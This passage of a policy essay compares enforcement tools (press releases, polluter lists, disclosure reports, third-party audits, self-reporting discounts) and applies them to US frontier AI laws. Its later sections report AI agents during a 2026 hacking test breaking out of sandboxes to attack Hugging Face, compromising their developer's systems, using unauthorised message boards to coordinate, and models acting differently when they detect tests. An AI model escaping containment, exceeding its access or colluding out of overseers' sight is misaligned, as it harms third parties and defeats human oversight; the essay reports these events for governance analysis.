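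The regional offices did not always follow the rule, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by 24 percentage points. Inspectors then found 0.40 fewer violations per visit at neighbouring workplaces, from an average of 2.3. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives the effect of the release itself, about 1.7 fewer violations per visit, a fall of 73%. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) compares this with a 48% fall at a workplace that OSHA has inspected.

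The effect was smaller over larger areas, at about 0.7 fewer violations within 50 kilometres, but those areas contain many more workplaces. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

That number is uncertain. The margin of error around the 1.7 runs from about 0.4 to 2.9, and Johnson's 2017 draft gave the equivalent as "at least 40" inspections. The direction of the effect is much more certain, since it stayed the same when the distance, statistical method and sample were changed. Johnson still found fewer violations in the third year, though Edwin Foulke, a former head of OSHA, doubted in Safety+Health's *Regulation by Shaming* that press releases would have a long-term effect. Foulke also pointed out that an employer with a hundred small violations would never get a press release.

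A press release led to about 1.8 fewer violations at workplaces within 10 kilometres in counties with many unionised workplaces, but had no effect in counties with few. If managers had only concluded that OSHA was more likely to fine them, they should have responded in both places. Johnson argues that managers feared their own workers, who could use the news to demand safer conditions if they had the power to bargain. Areas with strong unions differ from others in many ways, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison at the cutoff.

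### British Columbia's list of polluters

In July 1990 the environment ministry of British Columbia, Canada, began publishing a list of firms that were breaking their waste permits. It updated the list twice a year and continued to prosecute polluters. *Incentives for Pollution Control* (Foulon, Lanoie and Laplante, 1999) could therefore compare naming with fines at the same plants. It followed 15 pulp and paper mills from 1987 to 1996. The province prosecuted these mills 126 times, but only 17 prosecutions ended in a fine, and the average fine was about C$34,000.

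After adjusting for each mill's output, location and earlier pollution, the researchers found that one appearance on the list cut a mill's discharge of organic waste by about 11% of the average and of suspended solids by about 14%. Fines improved compliance with the limit on organic waste but had no reliable effect on suspended solids. One more appearance on the list improved compliance with the organic waste limit almost five times as much as doubling the average fine would have.

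The comparison with fines makes the list look better because the fines were so small and rare that doubling them would have changed little. The ministry could also prosecute the firms it listed, so a mill may have taken its listing as a warning of legal trouble. The province's tougher permits, which came with a rise in the maximum fine from C$50,000 to C$3 million, cut organic waste about four times as much as one appearance on the list.

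The ministry also listed firms that were "of concern" but not necessarily breaking any rule, such as a landfill that attracted grizzly bears. Listing firms in this category had no clear effect on pollution. Firms complained that the criteria were subjective, and the ministry dropped the category in 1994. Publicity seems to work better when a firm is named for a definite breach.

The evidence on ranking is weaker. Indonesia began grading factories by colour in 1995, and Foulon and colleagues report that the graded plants cut their organic waste by about 45% within 18 months. That figure comes from a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may explain part of it. Restaurants in Los Angeles County began displaying hygiene grades in 1998, and Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie estimated in 2003 that the grades reduced hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%. But in 2019 Daniel Ho and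 colleagues traced most of the apparent fall to a salmonella outbreak that had raised admissions before the grades began.

### Annual reports on drinking water

Since 1999, American water suppliers have had to tell their customers each year which contaminants they found and which limits they broke. Suppliers with at least 10,000 customers must mail the report to them. Those with 501 to 9,999 can publish it in a local newspaper, and smaller ones only have to provide it on request.

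Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Suppliers that had to mail their reports cut their total violations by 30% to 44%. The Transparency Policy Project says their severe health violations fell by 40% to 57%.

Bennear and Olmstead later worked with Jonathan Baker to extend the research to about 46,900 suppliers across the country. In *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (2022), they matched suppliers above each size threshold with similar ones below it and compared how their violations changed. Requiring suppliers to publish a report reduced health violations by about 33%, and the effect lasted for all four years the economists could observe. Mailing the report added little, though that result changed with the statistical method.

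It is unclear who, if anyone, punished the suppliers. Water suppliers are local monopolies, so customers could not switch, and very little of the water sold is for drinking. The effect did not vary with an area's income or politics, though it might have if residents had complained to their representatives. Baker and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that operators learned from the process and improved how they ran their plants, but the researchers could not test this directly. Operators had been reporting violations to regulators for years, so they probably did not discover any new ones. They may have paid more attention to the violations they knew about when they had to explain them to the public.

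The finding has weaknesses. In one version of the analysis, the effect disappeared once the researchers left out suppliers with more than 10,000 customers. State agencies also correctly reported only about three-quarters of health violations to the federal database.

Suppliers can also improve their figures without improving their water. Bennear and colleagues found in 2009 that some Massachusetts suppliers took extra samples to avoid a violation. A large supplier broke the limit for bacteria if more than 5% of its monthly samples tested positive. A supplier with 3 positive samples out of 50 would be at 6%, but ten more clean samples would bring it down to 5%, which was within the limit.

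### What investors do

The first US Toxics Release Inventory, published in June 1989, showed how much of each listed chemical individual factories had released. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton 1995) found that journalists were more likely to write about firms with higher figures, and that the reporting firms lost an average of about $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the inventory was published. Konar and Cohen (1997) reported that the firms whose shares had fallen most later cut their releases more than others in their industries.

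A loss of $4.1 million is small for a listed company. It may also have had little to do with reputation, since investors could have expected clean-up bills, lawsuits or stricter rules.

Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, estimated a company's loss of reputation as the fall in its share value on news of a violation, minus what it paid in fines, damages and clean-up costs. The asset manager Mirova reports the results in a summary of the same title. Across 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, shares fell by an average of 1.69% on the first report of an allegation. Where the researchers knew the penalties, legal costs averaged 2.26% of the company's market value and the loss in share value only 0.62%.

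For a company worth $10 billion, that means $226 million in legal costs and a $62 million fall in share value. Investors may already have expected some of the costs. In a comparison that left out cases first reported at settlement, damage to reputation made up about a fifth of the loss, an amount not statistically distinguishable from zero. Karpoff and colleagues concluded that the law disciplines polluters and that reputation adds little.

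Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) reproduced the result and found no significant loss of reputation in newer data either. Jones and Rubin (2001), in *Effects of harmful environmental events on reputations of firms*, studied 73 incidents involving oil and electricity companies and found no significant response in share prices overall.

### Who bears the harm

Karpoff and his co-authors found the opposite for fraud, where damage to reputation made up more than 90% of firms' losses. The victims of a fraud are usually people the firm deals with, who can demand better terms or go elsewhere. A family living downstream of a factory may never have bought anything from it, and so may have no business to take elsewhere. Jones and Rubin also conclude that markets punish firms for harming their customers or suppliers.

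This explanation also fits Johnson's result, since workers bear the risk of an unsafe workplace and deal with the employer every day. It explains less about water suppliers, whose customers bear the harm but cannot leave. The operators' own attention is a better explanation in that case.

The studies also measure different things. Karpoff's method tests whether a firm's losses exceed its legal penalties. But publicity can change a firm's behaviour if it costs the firm more than compliance would. Many workplace hazards are cheap to fix, so modest trouble from workers could be enough, even if shareholders would never notice it.

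Where publicity works mainly by warning of legal penalties, it will have little effect if those penalties are small, as they are under the American AI laws.

Most of the severe risks those laws cover fall on people who are not the developer's customers. If a developer skips a test of whether its model helps people make biological weapons, its customers get the same product, perhaps sooner. Customers have more reason to react if a model leaks their data or damages their systems, but when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the victim was another company. Investors do react when the product looks bad. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day in February 2023 after an advertisement showed its Bard chatbot getting a fact wrong.

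A developer's staff are the closest match to Johnson's workers. They seldom belong to unions, but top AI researchers have bargaining power because they are few and rival companies compete to hire them. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive, and he was back within days. They were not trying to enforce a safety rule, and many stood to gain from a planned share sale. Publicity about a violation would put pressure on a developer through its staff only if enough of them cared more about safety than about growth.

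### California's anonymous summaries

From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must produce anonymised, aggregated summaries of incident reports each year, which will not name the developers that submitted them. Individual incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute. Cal OES tells developers and members of the public on its reporting portal page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, that they can submit reports confidentially.

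A newspaper might therefore learn that California had four incidents in a year but not which companies had them, so customers, employees and rivals would not know which company to pressure. The effect Johnson found relied on local papers naming the employer and describing what it had done wrong.

There are good reasons for confidentiality. An incident report may describe how a model evaded its monitoring or how a thief got access to its weights, and somebody else could copy the method. The law requires the office to leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers also decide, at least at first, whether an event meets the legal definition, and a developer that expects publicity has more reason to decide that it does not.

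Publishing names after the developer has fixed the weakness would solve much of the security problem, but developers would still have an incentive to stay silent. Anonymity will be difficult in any case, because there are so few large developers that people in the industry will probably recognise the company if the office describes an incident in any detail. The summaries may therefore have to be vague.

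OSHA avoided much of this problem by naming employers after its own inspectors had found violations and imposed fines. California could likewise publicise each violation it proves while keeping incident reports confidential. The confidentiality rule does not stop the Attorney General from naming a developer in a lawsuit, as Bonta did with OpenAI. But a state that does not inspect will prove few violations to publicise.

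California requires developers to publish, under their own names, their safety frameworks and the reports that accompany new models. The drinking-water evidence suggests that this could improve developers' conduct even if few outsiders read the documents. But water suppliers had to publish measurements and admit which limits they had broken. Developers write their own frameworks, and no rule requires them to list the times they failed to follow them.

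### Scorecards and voluntary promises

Private groups have taken on some of the naming and ranking. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asks a panel of outside experts to grade developers from A to F. In its July 2025 *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic got the highest grade, C+, while OpenAI got C and Google DeepMind C−. In December 2025, Anthropic still had C+, OpenAI had risen to C+ and Google DeepMind to C. Meta got a D both times. These small changes could reflect different questions or a different panel as easily as safer practice.

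The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by academics at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. Much of that rise came from companies giving the researchers information they had not made public before, which is fairly good evidence that being scored prompts disclosure. The average then fell to 40 in December 2025, although the researchers had changed the criteria and added companies. The large American developers clustered in the middle, and the researchers suggested that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but see little benefit in leading.

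In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues checked whether 16 companies had kept the voluntary promises they made to the White House from 2023 onwards. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Wang's team could score only what the companies had disclosed, so a company that protected its weights well but didn't disclose how would also score zero.

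The Seoul pledge to publish safety frameworks had a similarly mixed result. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 companies that signed had published one, according to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

Outside criticism may have some effect on promises that are easy to keep. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 without a safety report, and critics said that this broke its earlier commitments. After several weeks of bad press, it published a short document in April and a longer one by the end of that month, though it may have planned to do so anyway. Anthropic must have expected criticism when it dropped a promise that was harder to keep, its commitment to pause development, in February 2026, but it did so anyway.

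Nobody has tested scorecards the way Johnson tested press releases, because there are too few developers and no cutoff separates companies that got bad publicity from similar ones that did not. Scorecards also resemble British Columbia's "of concern" heading more than its list of proven violations, because most of the practices they criticise are legal.

### Would a stock-market listing add pressure?

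A listed company's share price falls when bad news comes out, and its executives usually own shares. A listing could therefore increase R for a developer that now relies on private investors.

Suppose a listed developer is worth $300 billion and can gain $500 million by breaking a safety rule. If news of the violation cut its share price by 1.69%, the average fall in Karpoff's sample, shareholders would lose about $5.1 billion. Even with a 10% chance of detection, the expected loss would be $507 million, slightly more than the gain.

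But Karpoff's evidence suggests that those falls mostly reflected the legal costs investors expected. A $1 million fine under a state AI law would give investors no reason to cut a company's value by $5 billion. The much larger European fine would give them more reason, as would a lawsuit that might stop the company from selling a model.

A stock market listing would do more to deter false statements. Listed companies must tell investors about important risks, and shareholders can sue if a company misled them and its shares fell when the truth came out. A listed developer that lied about its safety tests would be deceiving people it deals with, the kind of conduct that cost firms their reputations in the fraud cases. Shareholders could also recover their own losses, and the $1 million cap would not apply. A company could still reduce this risk by promising less, as it can with its safety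 framework.

Shareholders may also push for faster releases, because they share in the profits and bear only a small part of the harm from any catastrophe. They may also have little say, as at Meta, which has been listed since 2012 but where Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes. Listed developers did not appear more careful in the December 2025 grades. Google DeepMind, owned by a listed company, and Meta both scored below Anthropic and OpenAI, which were then private. But Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so a violation by their AI teams might barely move their share prices. A company that sold little except AI models would be more exposed.

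## Audits by outside parties

Employees, customers and investors can react to a violation only after someone has found it, and the American AI laws don't provide for inspectors. Illinois will instead require each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Audits cost the state little, and a private firm can often pay experts more than a government agency can. But an auditor who depends on a company for work may prefer not to find violations.

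### What makes an audit independent

A third-party audit falls somewhere between a regulator's inspection and a company's tests of its own models, depending on who chooses the auditor, who pays, what the auditor may see and who receives the findings.

| Examination | Who chooses the examiner | Who pays | What the examiner may see | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Water Act inspection | Regulator | State | Premises, records, equipment, own samples | Regulator |
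| Developer's own evaluation | Developer | Developer | Whatever the company allows its staff to see | Developer, which decides how much detail to publish |
| Gujarat audit, old system | Plant | Plant | The plant's emissions | Regulator |
| Gujarat audit, experimental system | Lottery | Common pool | The plant's emissions | Regulator |
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | Developer | Developer | All material reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | Developer; state and public get a redacted copy |

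Audits also differ in what they cover. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a compliance review, which checks whether a developer follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework and its safeguards are good enough. A developer with a very weak framework can therefore pass a compliance review by following it.

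### Gujarat's auditors before the experiment

Gujarat, the Indian state where the lottery of extra inspections had little effect, has also required outside audits of plants with a high potential to pollute since 1996. An auditor measured each plant's emissions and sent the readings to the regulator. IGC's *Does improved regulatory enforcement reduce industrial pollution* reports that the plant hired the auditor, negotiated the price and could drop the auditor after a year. The regulator could decertify auditors who reported inaccurately, but UNEP, the UN's environment agency, notes that auditors still understated pollution despite this and other safeguards.

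*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues) found that auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, when 59% actually were. Auditors tended to report readings just under the limit. Many charged less than it cost to take the readings, so some probably never took them.

Of 100 such plants, 59 would be breaking the limit, and the audits would reveal at most seven of them. A regulator that relied on the audits would detect at most 12% of violators, whatever fine it threatened.

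### The auditor experiment

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator for two years on all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to have audits. They drew lots to move 233 plants to a new system and left 240 under the old one. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary from the research network that supported the trial, describes four changes:

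- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A common pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $1,000.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings. Auditors knew this could happen but not when.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

According to J-PAL, the people who repeated the readings used the same technology and procedures as the auditors. A large gap between the two readings therefore suggested that the auditor was responsible.

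J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to submit a false reading, and that the plants they audited cut their emissions by 28%. Some individual readings were still false, but IGC reports that the assigned auditors' readings were, on average, statistically indistinguishable from the true values.

Among the 100 plants, an 80% cut would reduce the number of violators with clean reports from 52 to about ten. The regulator would then learn of about 49 of the 59 violators.

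The researchers measured the plants' pollution in a separate survey at the end, so the fall in emissions does not depend on the auditors' reports. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, which fits the earlier finding that Gujarat's regulator kept its harsh punishments for extreme violators. Quartz's *India cut pollution by not letting the polluters pay to be audited* quotes the researchers' explanation that plants presumably understood that the regulator would now get more reliable reports. The audits changed the plants' behaviour because the results were read by a regulator that could close the plants.

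The changes were tested as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Accuracy pay started a year after the others, but comparing the two years would not isolate its effect, because by then auditors had also had a year's experience of the repeat checks. The result supports adopting all four changes, but it is much weaker evidence about adopting only the cheapest.

Ryan told Quartz that the main lesson was to assign auditors instead of letting firms hire them. Some evidence from outside India supports this. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill studied almost 17,000 audits of factories that supply global brands, and found in 2016 that auditors recorded fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit. The study was not an experiment, so factories that paid for their own audits may have differed in other ways.

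Gujarat changed its rules in 2015 to require random assignment.

### Audit duties passed and dropped

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, its first bill to require audits of frontier AI developers. Developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and publish a redacted report. The Attorney General could have demanded the unredacted version. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, mainly because it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

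Newsom then set up a working group, which recommended independent assessment of developers' risks. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added yearly audits to a draft of SB 53, starting in 2030 to give a market of qualified auditors time to develop. The committee compared self-assessment to students grading their own exams, and argued that the state should help create an auditing industry if the market did not.

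The draft went further than Illinois later did in two ways. It required the auditor to list any part of a framework that was too unclear for anyone to judge whether the developer had followed it. This would have exposed vague promises, which are the easiest way to avoid a duty to follow a plan. It also required the auditor to send a summary directly to the Attorney General, and auditors who broke the rules could be fined up to $10,000.

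The final versions of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not require outside audits, though earlier versions of both did. New York's legislature had passed the requirement, but *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that negotiators removed it after months of talks in which industry had heavy influence. Developers in California must still describe how they use outside assessors, but they need not promise to use any.

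Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local (2026) that California could have begun setting up mandatory audits if SB 1047 had become law. A yearly audit might have missed the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted only a few days, but an auditor could have examined the company's monitoring beforehand.

### What Illinois and Europe require

The auditor in Illinois must decide whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the rules on frameworks and disclosure. The Illinois General Assembly's text requires the report to explain any material deviation and assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework. The lead auditor signs the report, and the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

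The audit does not have to cover the duty to report incidents, which is in a different section of the act. An auditor might still notice an unreported incident, since the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents.

The developer decides what to redact, within limits set by the act, and must give reasons for each redaction where it safely can. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The act exempts any unredacted reports held by an agency from public records requests, so its drafters evidently expected the state might obtain some. But an attorney general who sees only the redacted copy may have to sue to learn what is missing.

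The act bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, but its audit clause does not specify whether an ordinary business relationship counts. In 2024 the accounting firm PwC became a reseller of OpenAI's business products and its largest corporate customer, and in 2025 Deloitte announced that it would give Anthropic's Claude to 470,000 employees. Disqualifying auditors with such contracts would leave developers few large accounting firms to choose from, while allowing them would let a firm audit a company whose products it sells.

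The final version of the European Code of Practice, published in July 2025, requires signatories to have qualified outside evaluators test models with systemic risk. A developer can skip this if the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if the developer has searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. The developer itself, not an outside party, reviews at least once a year whether it is following its own framework.

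The European Commission already has the legal power to appoint and pay its own outside experts as examiners, while Illinois lets the developer choose and pay the examiner.

### Gujarat's changes applied to AI

Illinois forbids developers from making an auditor's fee depend on the result. That rules out the crudest form of bribery, but the audit clause does not stop a developer from changing auditors after a bad report, so an auditor who wants to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for four more years. If a critical report carries a 50% chance of losing the contract, it would cost the auditor an expected $4 million.

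A state agency could remove most of that pressure by choosing the auditor. It could draw at random from a short list of firms it had approved for each developer. Without the list, a random draw would be risky because so few firms are qualified, and it might pick one that lacks the skills or also works for a rival. The random draw would also make it harder for a developer to lobby the agency for a friendly auditor.

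A common pool would be easy to set up. New York's new AI office will recover its costs from the large developers, and Illinois could pay auditors from a similar levy. The fee would have to be high enough to cover thorough audits, because audit firms under Gujarat's old system did poor work when they were paid less than the measurements cost.

Repeat checks need a second auditor who has access to the same confidential material and redoes a random part of the first auditor's work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar, an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It inspects the files of firms that audit listed companies, and it can fine those firms or bar them from such audits. An AI version would be able to withdraw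 an auditor's accreditation.

Paying auditors for accuracy is the hardest change to copy, because the state can't reward a correct finding unless someone knows the right answer.

### How deep an audit should go

Brundage and his colleagues want auditors to see training processes, computing budgets, governance records and the inner workings of models, and to interview staff. They describe four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence a reader should have in an audit's conclusions.

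At level 1, the best of current practice, outsiders mostly assess particular systems and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, the auditor sees more confidential information, depends less on the company's statements and looks at the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. An auditor could rule out important deception by the company only at level 4.

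On this scale, a determined company could still mislead its auditor even in a good audit in the next few years. The Illinois act sets no level, though the right it gives auditors to all "reasonably necessary" material could support level 2. Developers may require auditors to read documents on site and restrict note-taking, which could make the auditor's work hard to check later.

A yearly report can also go out of date within weeks if a developer changes a model or its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and want the findings to expire when those assumptions no longer hold. They also want new reviews after major releases and serious incidents.

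The paper also calls for safe harbours, which are legal protections for people who meet stated conditions. Without them, an auditor who tries to get dangerous instructions out of a model, or probes a company's security, might be sued for breaking its terms of use. The protection would cover only good-faith work that follows established practice, so careless auditors would remain liable. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR and Apollo Research, which already assess models for developers, so they have experience of the field's problems and also a stake in its growth.

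Homewood and his colleagues set out cheaper and more demanding versions of a voluntary review. In the lightest, a large accounting firm reads public documents and organisation charts, and the company announces only that a review took place, so outsiders would learn almost nothing about compliance. In the fullest, the accountants work with technical experts who also examine codebases and monitoring systems. The company then publishes a summary and delays some development or release decisions until it complies in key areas.

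Fuller audits turn a company's safety framework into a list of controls before the review starts. For example, a promise to "protect model weights" might become a rule that two named people must approve every copy. An auditor can then check a sample of copies and count those without both approvals. Writing the controls in advance also forces the company to settle what its promises mean. OpenAI and the Midas Project were still disputing the meaning of OpenAI's promises after GPT-5.3-Codex was released.

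Outside reviewers create risks of their own. Homewood and colleagues cite research that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020, and stolen model weights could do far more damage than most leaks. They recommend measures such as supervised reading rooms and a log of every file the reviewer opens. Staff may also hold back in interviews if they expect their managers to find out what they said.

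### The inquiry into OpenAI's agents

The best-documented outside examination of a frontier developer so far is the inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, into the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI invited the investigators, though no law required it to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the inquiry in unusual detail.

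OpenAI set the dates the inquiry covered. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives them as 7 to 13 July. METR gives 26 June to 13 July, but says that nearly all the transcripts it read were from 7 July or later. OpenAI said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems that day. Checking that claim was outside the scope of the inquiry. The closing date was easier to defend because Hugging Face also reported cutting off access on 13 July.

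The dates still left out important events. OpenAI had disclosed that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May and had continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July.

The two sides agreed on seven questions on 29 July. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, what they did, their reasoning, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the behaviour. All other questions were out of scope, including:

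- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked;
- how far the security breach had gone;
- how well OpenAI had investigated the incident and planned to fix the causes;
- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, or how it arose in training.

Mission Local reports that the investigators agreed, at OpenAI's request, to limit their examination of the company's conduct. METR says only that the two sides agreed on the limits. The inquiry examined what the models had done and left out most of what a compliance auditor would ask about the company. Calvin praised the report but said it barely touched on OpenAI's organisational failures. An Illinois audit would have to assess the internal controls that this inquiry left out.

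The investigators had better access than the terms might suggest. The original plan was for two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts that it had selected, and they told the company that the data was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total, and added 1,196 transcripts from a much simpler search, some of which they already had. The investigators traced a sample of messages to their sources and concluded that the final set covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the main message board. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

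METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, because the transcripts were too long for people to read in full. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse the evidence. They warned that the AI analysis was often unreliable and probably contained errors that nobody caught.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators had the right to describe the terms of the inquiry, and they stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. This protects readers better than an ordinary redacted report does, because the investigators tell them whether the redactions removed anything important to the conclusions.

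METR refused a fee from OpenAI but still depended on the company's goodwill. It wrote that its work depends on good relationships with companies and that it did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected some of its decisions during drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. Gujarat's auditors feared losing a client's fees, whereas an unpaid investigator can fear losing access. A legal right of access would help with that fear, but payment from a common pool would not.

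### Nothing to measure twice

In Gujarat, a second person could check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney with the same equipment and units. Emissions vary from day to day, so one disagreement proved little, but repeated gaps in the same direction showed that an auditor was cheating. The regulator could then pay auditors according to their accuracy.

Most duties in the AI laws produce no such number. Two honest auditors could read the same records and disagree about whether a developer's safeguards matched its framework, and the state could not fairly cut either one's pay. Test scores are closer to such a number, since another team can run the same test on the same model. But the score depends on how skilfully the team draws out the model's abilities, and some models behave differently when they appear to detect a test.

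The second team also needs access to the model itself. METR could not query the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant the investigators could study only the model's records.

Some evidence can still be checked twice. Computer logs can show whether a promised test ran before a release date, who had access to the weights and how much computing power a training run used. A law could require developers to keep such records in a fixed form so that a second auditor could check them. These checks would show whether a company took the steps it promised, but would reveal much less about whether those steps worked.

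Regulators could also test auditors on cases with a known answer. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which could question the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed. An accrediting body could use exercises like this to measure an auditor's skill and to decide how much access an audit needs. The exercises would not show whether an auditor will report honestly on a paying client. Gujarat's old system failed because auditors reported dishonestly, even though they had the equipment to measure the smoke correctly.

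## Incident reporting and whistleblowers

An auditor who visits once a year may not learn of a model's escape until months later, if at all. The developer's own staff usually know first, so all four AI laws require developers to report serious incidents. But a report can lead to a lawsuit, bad publicity or an order to change how the company works, and the developer can often keep quiet instead.

### Why a firm would report against itself

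Arun Malik, in a 1993 article on pollution, and Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, in a 1994 article on law enforcement in general, worked out when a firm will confess. A firm that reports a violation pays a penalty r for certain. A firm that hides the violation pays a larger penalty F, but only if the regulator finds out anyway, which happens with probability p. The firm reports if

r < p × F.

Suppose a factory spills solvent into a river at night. The fine for a hidden spill is $1 million, and the regulator discovers one hidden spill in five, so hiding costs the factory $200,000 on average. If the fine for a reported spill is $190,000, the factory reports.

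Kaplow and Shavell showed that the regulator gives up very little by offering this discount. Without it, the regulator would discover 20 of 100 hidden spills and collect $20 million. With it, the regulator collects $19 million and learns about all 100. Factories have almost as much reason to prevent spills as before, and inspectors can spend their time on firms that have reported nothing. Malik pointed out that the regulator now has to punish 100 firms instead of 20, which is a drawback if each penalty takes a court case.

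Reporting also has costs that no regulator can waive, such as lawyers, staff time and bad publicity. Suppose these total $30,000 for the factory. If the chance of discovery is 5%, hiding the spill costs $50,000 on average, so the factory reports only if the fine for a reported spill is below $20,000. If the chance is less than 3%, the factory hides the spill even when the state waives the whole fine.

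Some managers will report incidents because the law requires it. The rest will report only if an inspector, a victim or an insider might reveal the incident first.

### How accurate polluters' reports have been

Researchers found little sign that paper mills reported differently when an inspector was present. But the mills knew the regulator could sample the same water.

Reports that are harder to check have been less reliable. In 2006, Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared what American factories reported to the Toxics Release Inventory with readings from government air monitors. Some of the large drops in emissions that factories reported did not appear in the monitor readings. The reported figures for lead and nitric acid also lacked the pattern of first digits that real measurements usually have, in which far more numbers begin with 1 than with 9.

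Valerie Karplus, Shuang Zhang and Douglas Almond used satellite data to check sulphur dioxide emissions from Chinese coal power stations after the government tightened the limits on them in 2014. The stations' own instruments showed emissions falling. In the regions with the strictest new limits, where stations had the most to gain from cheating, the satellite data did not confirm the fall.

All these firms filed routine figures on a fixed schedule, so a missing report was obvious. An AI developer reports only when something has gone wrong, so an office that receives no reports can't tell whether the developer had no incidents or hid them.

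### A discount for confessing

The US Environmental Protection Agency has offered something close to Kaplow and Shavell's discount since 1995, under an Audit Policy it revised in 2000. A firm that finds its own violation can avoid all of the part of the fine based on the violation's seriousness. To qualify, it must have found the violation through an audit or similar system, disclosed it within 21 days, and normally corrected it within 60 days. A firm that meets every condition except using an audit or similar system gets 75% off that part of the fine. The agency generally won't recommend criminal prosecution of the firm, but it can still collect whatever the firm saved by not complying.

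The policy excludes violations that caused serious actual harm, repeat violations, and violations that the firm disclosed only because the government or someone else was about to find them.

Because the agency can still collect the savings, not every firm gains by accepting the offer. Suppose a firm saved $100,000 by violating the rules, and the agency would add $500,000 for the seriousness of the violation if it found the violation itself. Confessing costs the firm $100,000, and hiding costs it, on average, $600,000 times the chance of discovery. The firm therefore confesses only if it thinks that chance is above about 17%.

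In a 2008 article, Michael Toffel and Jodi Short found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations under the policy if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them, as the theory predicts. In 2011 they found that facilities that had disclosed violations went on to comply better and have fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals than facilities that had not. Regulators also inspected the disclosers less, which Toffel and Short concluded was justified.

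The firms chose whether to disclose, so those that did may have been improving already. Toffel and Short found in 2010 that facilities with poor records were much less likely to keep their promises to police themselves, and that facilities under heavy surveillance were more likely to. Firms disclosed many violations under the policy, but Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found in 2004 that most were minor, such as missing paperwork.

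California's incident reporting rules include no discount, and a developer that reports gets no protection from other claims over the same incident. The main benefit they offer is confidentiality.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test, ExploitGym, contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no model the company had tried could solve. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking. It ran the models in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were not supposed to reach the internet.

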